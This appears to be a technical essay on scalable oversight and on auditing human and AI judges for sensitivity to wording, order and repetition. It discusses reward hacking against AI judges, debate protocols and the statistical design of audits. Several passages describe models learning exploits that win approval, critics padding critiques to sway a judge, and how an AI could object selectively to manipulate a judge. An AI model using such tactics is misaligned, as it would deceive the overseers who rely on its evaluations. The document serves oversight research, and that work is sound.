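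GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Comparing their verdicts before and after the research would have revealed nothing suspicious.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it was correct. But some increase in confidence is reasonable. If a search would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one, finding nothing should raise confidence from 75% to 81%, even when the answer is wrong. Participants' confidence did rise less for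 wrong answers than for right ones, so their research had some value, but it was probably poor at finding errors. Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 192 people and an older model, gave a similar result. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Showing people arguments for both answers raised their accuracy to 73%, which was no significant improvement on the model alone. These were simple forms of help for people without expertise, and stronger methods or expert judges might do better.

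### Sound arguments that lose their force

Some sound arguments need a particular order. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes multiplies together all the primes on any finite list and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. A reader who is told about the remainder before learning what number is being divided may not follow the proof. This dependence on order is harmless, like the legitimate kinds described earlier.

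Other sound arguments need an apt example to be convincing. A game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but people often refuse to believe the proof. The answer is easier to see if there are 100 doors and the host opens 98. The first pick is right only 1% of the time, so the car is almost certainly behind the other closed door. The proof for three doors does not need this example, but someone who removed it as decoration would make a sound argument less convincing.

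Expert judgment can become less convincing when it is rephrased. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are justified in being 90% confident of many conclusions even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check. An experienced physicist may recognise the right approach to a problem from having solved hundreds like it. If someone rewrites this judgment as explicit steps, it may look weak even though the physicist is reliable.

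In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Neither condition depends on the reader, so a proof that confuses somebody is still sound. An argument can therefore be sound even if its persuasiveness varies with framing, order or the reader's state.

If an evaluator understands an argument equally well in two presentations and gets the same evidence from both, but finds it persuasive in only one, we can at least conclude that something other than the reasons influenced one or both verdicts. This weaker claim doesn't count a tired reader's changed verdict against a long proof, because the reader may understand the proof less well when tired. It also doesn't show which verdict is wrong. A verdict that changes with the presentation is therefore a reason to investigate the verdicts, but not to reject the argument.

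### What a flag is worth

The probability that a flagged output is an exploit depends on how common exploits are. Suppose 10% of outputs are exploits, and the check flags 60% of exploits and 15% of sound outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, it flags 60 of the 100 exploits and 135 of the 900 sound outputs, so 31% of flagged outputs (60 of 195) are exploits. Of the 805 outputs that pass, 40 (5%) are exploits.

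The same result follows from Bayes' rule. A flag is four times as likely for an exploit as for a sound output, so it raises the odds of an exploit from 1:9 to 4:9. A developer who discarded every flagged output would still lose more than twice as many sound outputs as exploits.

Checking that evaluators understood both versions should remove some false alarms. If the check cut the share of sound outputs flagged from 15% to 5% and the same exploits were still flagged, 57% of flagged outputs would be exploits. The share of exploits among outputs that pass would fall only from 5.0% to 4.5%, because an evaluator can understand both versions and still not notice that a trial was invented.

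### Training against the check

The 60% in this example is an average over the exploits a system currently produces. Suppose three quarters of them depend on presentation, such as a confident summary in bold type, and the check flags 75% of these. The rest are framing-robust, and the check flags 15% of them, the same rate as for sound outputs. The developer discards flagged outputs and trains the model to imitate those that pass. If the new model learns no new exploits and produces the two kinds in the proportions that passed, the check will flag only 43% of its exploits. Two more rounds of this selection lower the rate to 27% and then 19%.

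Training may also make exploits more common, because they earn approval. The table shows how this could mislead a developer who watches only the number of flags.

| Situation | Outputs flagged per 1,000 | Flagged outputs that are exploits | Passed outputs that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% are exploits and the check flags 60% of them | 195 | 31% | 5% |
| 10% are exploits and the check flags 20% of them | 155 | 13% | 9% |
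| 30% are exploits and the check flags 20% of them | 165 | 36% | 29% |

From the first row to the last, exploits become almost six times as common among the outputs that pass. The number of flags falls by 30 over the same rows, which could be mistaken for progress.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports a drop of this kind in an experiment with an AI judge. The experiment trained a small model on school mathematics problems by rewarding answers that the model itself judged correct. The model had to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy near 20%. During training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed the same. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 35% to 9%, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed at about 4%.

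Models from two other families, which had taken no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards, so these errors did not depend on a quirk of one judge. The accepted wrong answers had become shorter and tidier, with arithmetic mistakes instead of tricks of style, so rewording would probably not have exposed them. The problem was much smaller when the model could reason step by step, because it then made fewer errors for training to exploit.

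The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer it was shown, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. However, it could solve about 93% of these problems itself. Recchia and colleagues' participants also recorded a view before they saw GPT-4's answer, but this did not protect them because they knew little about the subjects. Evaluators of fuzzy tasks may often be in the same position.

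Another defence is to train an opponent alongside the system. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems for a weaker judge whose weights stayed fixed. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic attacking each solution, the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones stayed fairly stable. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

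In early experiments, the critic also exploited the judge's preference for length, writing longer and longer critiques and winning almost every time. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words. The limit removed a feature of presentation that had been winning verdicts, but it also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

### Arguments that survive wrong human answers

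The invariance check varies the presentation but does not change the evaluator's mistaken beliefs. Some debate protocols instead assume that some judgments are wrong and require an argument to hold up despite those errors.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate protocol designed for obfuscated arguments. A prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability. To win, the prover must identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low, so an error that nobody can locate no longer helps the prover.

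The drawback is that an honest argument has to be stable. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning a quarter of those studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A 30-step proof has a ρ of 30 if an error in any step breaks it. The protocol may reject such a proof even if it is correct, because it cannot distinguish unstable true arguments from unstable false ones. The guarantee also depends on how well the debaters learn to play. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) found that trained agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information.

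Another protocol builds on UK AISI's model, described earlier, of a judge who errs on at most a fraction ε of questions. One AI debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false. Human answers to simpler questions settle the dispute, but Bob may choose a rule that selects at most a fraction ε of all questions and change the human answers to those questions however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives every such set of errors.

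Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can rewrite ten answers. He can break a chain of five steps by changing one answer, but to overturn an argument that rests on the majority of 25 separate measurements, all in its favour, he would have to change 13, more than the ten he can rewrite. This kind of robustness can protect against a blind spot that all raters share, if the blind spot affects few enough questions.

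Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so the protocol saves a copy of Bob before the debate and asks it whether it would reject the human answer to any given question. Sampling questions at random shows whether the copy rejects too many human answers. This works only if the copy has worked out in advance which answers it will need to reject.

The fraction also depends on which questions count. Developers could measure errors over the questions that people normally receive. But suppose people answer 99.9% of those correctly and always fail on one rare kind of statistical puzzle. Debaters trained to win could learn to ask only that kind, and the human answers would then always be wrong. Developers could instead measure errors over the questions that trained debaters ask. They can collect these questions, but they have no guarantee that people answer them well.

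A broad set of questions creates the opposite problem. Any single topic is a tiny part of the set, so Bob could rewrite every answer that bears on the dispute. Alice would then lose even when she was right, and the protocol would raise false alarms.

Nobody can measure ε directly without knowing the correct answers. One suggestion is to raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This finds roughly how much error the protocol can guard against while still making progress, but people may make more errors than that.

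## Auditing rater verdicts by paraphrase, reordering and repetition

A developer can test whether presentation influences its raters by having them judge some items again with the wording or order changed. The audit has to allow for occasion noise, which is the variation in a rater's verdicts on the same item at different times. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. If an auditor reworded the answers before the second session and 32% of verdicts changed, that would be no evidence that the wording mattered.

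### Setting up the audit

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model beats its old one partly because of its wording. The auditors start by sampling pairs of answers, one from each model. A random sample shows how common the problem is, but it may contain few verdicts that could easily change. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested typed decision models such as Jev and Clef Flash, which give a probability for each option. In most of the tests, irrelevant cues flipped 30% of verdicts made with less than 60% confidence, compared with 3% of those made with more than 90%. Auditors can therefore include extra close pairs, then weight the results so that these pairs count only in proportion to their share of the company's data.

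Next, a writer who has not seen the verdicts produces a plain version of each answer, and other people check that it is a neutral rephrasing and sounds as certain as the original, since a rewrite can turn "may" into "is". In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), participants compared a human-written scientific finding with a language model's version and rated which sounded more confident. They did not know that a model had written one of the texts, and the researchers randomised which text appeared on the left. Auditors can copy this procedure. They should reject bad paraphrases before any rater sees them, because afterwards they may be tempted to reject the ones that gave unwelcome results.

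The auditors then combine two wordings with two orders to make four versions of each pair. If the plain wording always put the new model's answer second, the auditors couldn't tell whether the wording or the position had reduced its votes. Session is a third factor, so in the second session some raters see a changed version and others see the same version again.

If each rater sees only one version, memory of an earlier verdict can't influence the result, but differences between raters add noise. Having the same raters judge two versions requires fewer people, but the auditors then have to limit the influence of the first verdict on the second. In both designs, the auditors should assign versions at random.

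*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a review in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported whether raters agreed with their own earlier verdicts. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that this measure could help explain why raters disagree with each other. Researchers have no agreed rule for how long to wait before repeating an item. Many studies repeat items within the same session, when people can easily remember them, though some researchers have waited two to eight weeks. A longer delay weakens memory but loses more raters and gives the rest more time to change their minds for good reasons. Mixing the repeats with new items helps make them harder to recognize. Raters should not see their earlier choice, since they may defend it instead of judging again, and people sometimes defend even choices they never made.

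Before collecting verdicts, the auditors should write down the main comparison, the rules for excluding raters and the smallest effect that would matter. Otherwise they could test a dozen features of the answers and report only the one that gave a striking result.

### Repeats, placebos and catch items

Identical repeats give the noise floor, the share of verdicts that change by chance. Lukassen and colleagues subtract it from the share that changes when they add a cue, and call the result the excess. The median typed decision model looked more robust than the median language-model judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests when measured by the raw share of unchanged verdicts, but in only three when measured by the excess. The raw share had favored the typed models because they hardly ever changed a verdict by chance.

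Evidence about human raters often lacks exact repeats as a control. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, 16.7% of scores for supposedly equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. That dataset contains no exact repeats, so we can't tell how much of the 16.7% came from the wording. In a small follow-up survey, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores to reworded prompts.

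A placebo control shows whether a particular change matters or whether any change would have had the same effect. Lukassen and colleagues added notes saying, for example, that one assistant was a refugee. These notes typically changed about 3% of verdicts beyond chance, but a placebo note saying "software engineer" changed about 4%. In an audit of confident closing summaries, the placebo could be a paraphrase that keeps the summary and rewords everything else. If the new model loses as many votes with this paraphrase as with one that removes the summary, the summary is probably not the reason for the loss.

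The audit should also test the cue on the better answer and the worse answer separately. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised a typical typed model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, because these models counted the citations against an answer. Adding one to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%. Someone who had added citations only to the worse answers would have concluded that they improved the models' judgment.

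Catch items identify careless raters. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses, so anyone who reported a large difference between them was probably not reading the responses.

### Second thoughts and persuasion

If a rater changes a verdict after hearing an objection, the objection may have persuaded them, or they may have changed their mind because someone asked them to think again. A neutral request to reconsider, with no objection, helps separate these explanations.

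In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) used this control with two AI judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the original request changed 2 of 200 decisions, and neutrally asking the judges to reconsider changed none. The researchers then argued for the rejected answer by expressing doubt, saying that experts disagreed, or giving reasons. The judges reversed 49% of their decisions, and 74% when the challenge cited experts. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the reversals moved away from them.

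The neutral arm shows that the challenges caused the reversals, but not that the judges followed the arguments. Every challenge favoured the answer the judge had rejected, so a judge that switched whenever anyone objected would have given the same result.

Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a counterbalanced audit, in which they chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's first decision. The judges reversed 19.4% of their decisions, but the challenges produced no net shift towards the favoured answer. The judges chose that answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after neutral reconsideration. These figures imply that about 53 of the 116 reversals went towards the favoured answer and about 63 went away from it, so the judges were about as likely to abandon a decision when the challenge supported it as when it opposed it.

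An AI system could still exploit such a judge if it could see the first decision, because it could object only when it had lost. How often this would work is unclear. By the same arithmetic, challenges that opposed the first decision reversed about 18% of decisions in the counterbalanced audit, compared with 49% in the first experiment, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the details of the set-up. People may also respond differently to the neutral request, since they could take "please reconsider" as a hint that they had made a mistake.

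Stability under repetition did not predict resistance to pressure in *Jagged Judges* (2026) either. Researchers at Meta tested nine AI judges on 14 tasks. Repeating the request, adding random characters to the instructions or swapping the order of two arguments changed an average of 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it was the fourth most persuadable under sustained pressure, changing 44%. The researchers used random characters because a paraphrase might subtly change the meaning, but random characters can't reveal whether a judge is swayed by tone.

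### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

Auditors can also vary the question. If a judge answers yes to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", it may prefer the word "yes", prefer the option printed first, or agree with whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities by giving ten AI models 20 moral dilemmas.

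Take the probability that a model endorses an action when "yes" means endorsement, and subtract the probability when "no" does. Call the difference d₁ if "yes" is printed first and d₂ if "no" is. Then

word part = ½(d₁ + d₂)

position part = ½(d₁ − d₂).

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning turned off, d₁ was −0.91, which splits into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. The model tended to avoid both the word "yes" and the first option, whichever action they stood for.

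This design cannot separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming, because "yes" always affirms the question. Huang therefore replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B, and independently varied the question, the meaning of each label and the printed order. GPT-5.6-Luna had looked almost unbiased in the yes-no format, with a d₁ of −0.08 and a word part of −0.03. With neutral labels, it endorsed an action about 42 percentage points more often when endorsing meant affirming the question than when it meant denying it. In the yes-no format, a bias against the word "yes" could have cancelled out this bias toward affirming. An audit that only reversed the question would have ranked Luna among the best models.

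The same design would work for people who approve or reject answers. Auditors could vary the question between "Is this answer safe?" and "Is this answer unsafe?", and have raters reply with coloured buttons whose meaning and position also vary. People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), citing earlier survey research, puts this effect at around 10%. A company that only asked whether answers were safe could therefore approve too many.

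### Flips, net shifts and sample size

Suppose n raters judge a pair twice. Let b be the number who switch from the new model's answer to the old one's, and c the number who switch the other way. Then

flip rate = (b + c) / n

net shift towards the new model = (c − b) / n.

An audit needs both the flip rate and the net shift. Chance raises the flip rate but tends to cancel out in the net shift. Suppose raters have no preference and guess each time, so half of them flip on an identical repeat. If a rewording makes 70% choose the old model's answer, half will still flip, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. The flip rate is no higher than on an identical repeat, although the net shift is 20 points. Conversely, the net shift can miss the effect of a rewording that pushes raters in opposite directions, because their changes offset each other.

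When raters judge several pairs, their verdicts are not independent. A mixed model allows for this by giving each rater and each pair its own adjustment:

log-odds of choosing the new model = β₀ + β₁W + β₂O + β₃T + β₄WO + u_rater + u_pair + s_pair W.

W is 1 for plain wording and 0 for the original. O is ½ if the new model's answer comes first and −½ if it comes second. T is 1 in the second session and 0 in the first. β₁ is the average effect of plain wording over both orders, and β₂ is the effect of position with the original wording. β₃ measures any change from judging again, and β₄ measures how much the effect of wording differs between the two orders. s_pair lets the effect of wording differ between pairs.

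Collecting more verdicts on the same items does not make up for having too few items. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but based the uncertainty estimates on at most 18 dilemmas, because the models might behave differently on other dilemmas.

For a comparison between two separate groups of raters, each giving one verdict, the number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

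The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). Detecting a move from 50% to 60% takes about 385 raters per group, and a move from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560. If the same people judge both versions and 30% of them change their verdicts, about 234 people are enough to detect a net shift of 10 percentage points, not counting a separate group that judges the same version twice.

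An audit can miss a real difference because it is too small, so finding none does not prove invariance. In an equivalence test, auditors choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points in either direction, and can conclude that any effect is smaller than this if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. With support near 50% and no true effect, the test needs about 1,710 raters per group for an 80% chance of success. Showing that an effect is negligible can therefore take more than four times as many raters as detecting a 10-point effect.

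Using similar reasoning, Lukassen and colleagues report a bias if the whole 95% interval for the excess is above 5 points, no bias if it is all below, and an unclear result otherwise. One model, Solar Decide, had the fewest reported biases, but seven of its twelve tests were unclear because it changed about a tenth of its verdicts on some identical repeats. Counting only reported biases would therefore have improved its ranking because of its inconsistency.

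### An invented audit

Suppose 800 raters each judge one of 100 pairs of answers, so eight people see each pair. Half the raters see the new model's answer first. Two weeks later, all 800 judge the same pair again, mixed in with new ones, with its answers in the same order. A random 400 see identical text. The others see plain paraphrases of both answers, without the new model's confident closing summary. In each group, 240 people (60%) chose the new model in the first session.

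| Text in the second session | Switched from new to old | Switched from old to new | Did not switch | Flip rate | Net shift towards the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50 | 46 | 304 | 24% | −1 point |
| Plain | 80 | 32 | 288 | 28% | −12 points |

The excess flip rate is 4 points (95% interval −2 to 10), so counting flips alone would give no clear result. But support for the new model fell from 60% to 48% with plain text, and only to 59% on identical repeats. The net shift beyond the repeats is −11 points (interval −18 to −4).

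People who have not seen the verdicts then recheck the paraphrases and find that three dropped a reason. Excluding those pairs leaves 388 raters in each group. With plain text, 71 switched to the old model and 32 to the new one. With identical text, 48 switched to the old model and 45 to the new one. The difference is now −9.3 points, with an interval from −16.3 to −2.3. This treats all raters as independent, although four in each group judged each pair. If changes of verdict within a pair correlate at 0.1, the interval widens to −17.3 to −1.3, which still excludes zero.

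The auditors can also use the first session to check whether answer position affected the votes. The new model won 248 of 400 votes when its answer came first and 232 of 400 when it came second, a difference of 4 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.7 to 9.7. Because the interval includes zero and extends past the auditors' 5-point margin, they have shown neither that position matters nor that its effect is negligible.

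The auditors can conclude that wording contributed to the new model's lead among these raters. They should not yet call the lead an exploit, because the plain versions may have been harder to follow. A few comprehension questions would test that. Until then, the company should not treat the 60% win rate as evidence that the new model's answers have better content.

### When nobody can judge again

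A developer often has only a record of old votes from people it can't contact. Statistical correction can then estimate how much a feature such as length contributed to them. The voting website Arena publishes rankings that control for style in this way. The method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds of choosing A = r_A − r_B + γx,

where x measures how much the two answers differ in the feature, and γ is how strongly voters respond to that difference. For length, x can be the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Fitting the formula to many votes estimates γ along with the ratings.

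Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and its answers are three times as long, so x is 0.5. If γ is also 0.5, length accounts for 0.25 of the 0.41 log-odds in A's favour. With equally long answers, A would be expected to win about 54% of votes. The formula can control for counts of headings, lists and bold text in the same way. It can control for sentiment too, if a language model first labels how positive or negative each answer is.

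This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody assigned the lengths at random. If longer answers tend to contain more useful reasons, γ includes some of that value, and the correction removes credit that longer answers deserve. The same problem affects sentiment if a model is always cheerful and cheerful answers also tend to be kind. The correction also misses unmeasured features. It adjusts the ranking as a whole and cannot identify which votes the style changed.

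An estimate from one kind of judge may not apply to another. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed model fell from 99% to 42%. Tone might not explain the whole fall, because the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. A correction for these models would have to add points for emotional writing, whereas a correction for people who enjoy cheerful answers would subtract points for cheerfulness.

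### Cost and failed items

The hypothetical audit would cost about $3,700 in wages if each session took ten minutes and raters earned $14 an hour, the rate paid in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking every item would be expensive and suggest repeating only a small subset.

Identifying which items failed takes many more verdicts than estimating an average effect. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people's preferences for the same content in text and audio. One person's rating of a text had a reliability of 0.24, where 1 is perfect. It took three or four raters per item to reach moderate reliability, and about nine to reach 0.74. The invented audit had only four raters per pair in each group, so it could not reliably identify the pairs responsible for the shift. The company would need more verdicts on the suspicious pairs before acting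 on any of them.

The remedy for a failed item depends on why it failed. *Data Annotation as Measurement* distinguishes between raters who ignore the instructions, instructions that are unclear, and items that contain too little information to judge. More training may help with the first problem, but only better instructions will help with the second. Managers often treat widespread disagreement as carelessness and refuse to pay the raters, which doesn't fix an unclear question.

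Dropping an item makes sense if raters have no real preference about it, as with a routine greeting. Dropping every unstable item would leave the reward model with little data on difficult questions, where guidance matters most. Unreliable raters are hard to screen out in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

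A developer can also reweight an item. If 60% of raters choose an answer in its original wording and 48% choose it in plain wording, the reward model could train on the average of 54% instead of a label that marks the answer as the clear winner. This reduces the reward for the wording but does not remove it. Items where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as medical advice, should go to experts who have time to check the facts.

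### AI judges as stand-ins

Audits would cost almost nothing if AI judges replaced people. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues report, the 1,600 verdicts in the invented audit would cost about $2.40 from a typical language-model judge of 2026 and about 6 cents from a typical typed model.

If an AI judge supplies the training signal, auditors should test that judge directly. But an AI judge is a poor substitute for people when auditors want to know how people respond. The AI judge in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted people's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and Dutta and Moharir's judges changed 1% of their verdicts on identical repeats, far fewer than people do. Models and people can even have opposite biases. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes an earlier study in which language models tended to answer no in English,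 whereas people tend to answer yes.

Using several AI judges does not solve this, because they tend to fail on the same items. In Lukassen and colleagues' data, a prompt's tendency to flip the verdicts of typed models correlated at 0.95 with its tendency to flip those of language-model judges. AI judges can still help choose what to test on people. A team could have them judge hundreds of paraphrases, then give human raters the ones that changed the most verdicts and a random sample of the rest. The random sample would show how often the AI judges had missed an effect.

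### Experiments on oversight methods

Scalable oversight methods, such as debate, help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. They rely on small changes in the input not producing drastically different results, which researchers may be unable to prove. UK AISI has therefore called for this kind of experiment, to measure how such changes affect human participants. It lists the problem among questions on which it knows of no earlier work.

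The programme behind the call has since awarded its first grants, announced in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. As of early December 2026, however, there seems to be no published human experiment that directly answers the call.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested whether debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries helped judges reach the right answer. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while the results for weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvements to declines. The study did not test whether a small change to a debate would alter the verdict.

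Researchers could build the missing experiment on debates like these. One group of judges would read a debate as it took place, and others would read it with the speakers' order reversed or their speeches neutrally paraphrased. Some judges would reread the same transcript two weeks later, to measure how often verdicts change when the text does not. Because the correct answers are known, the researchers could also count how many of the changed verdicts moved towards them.
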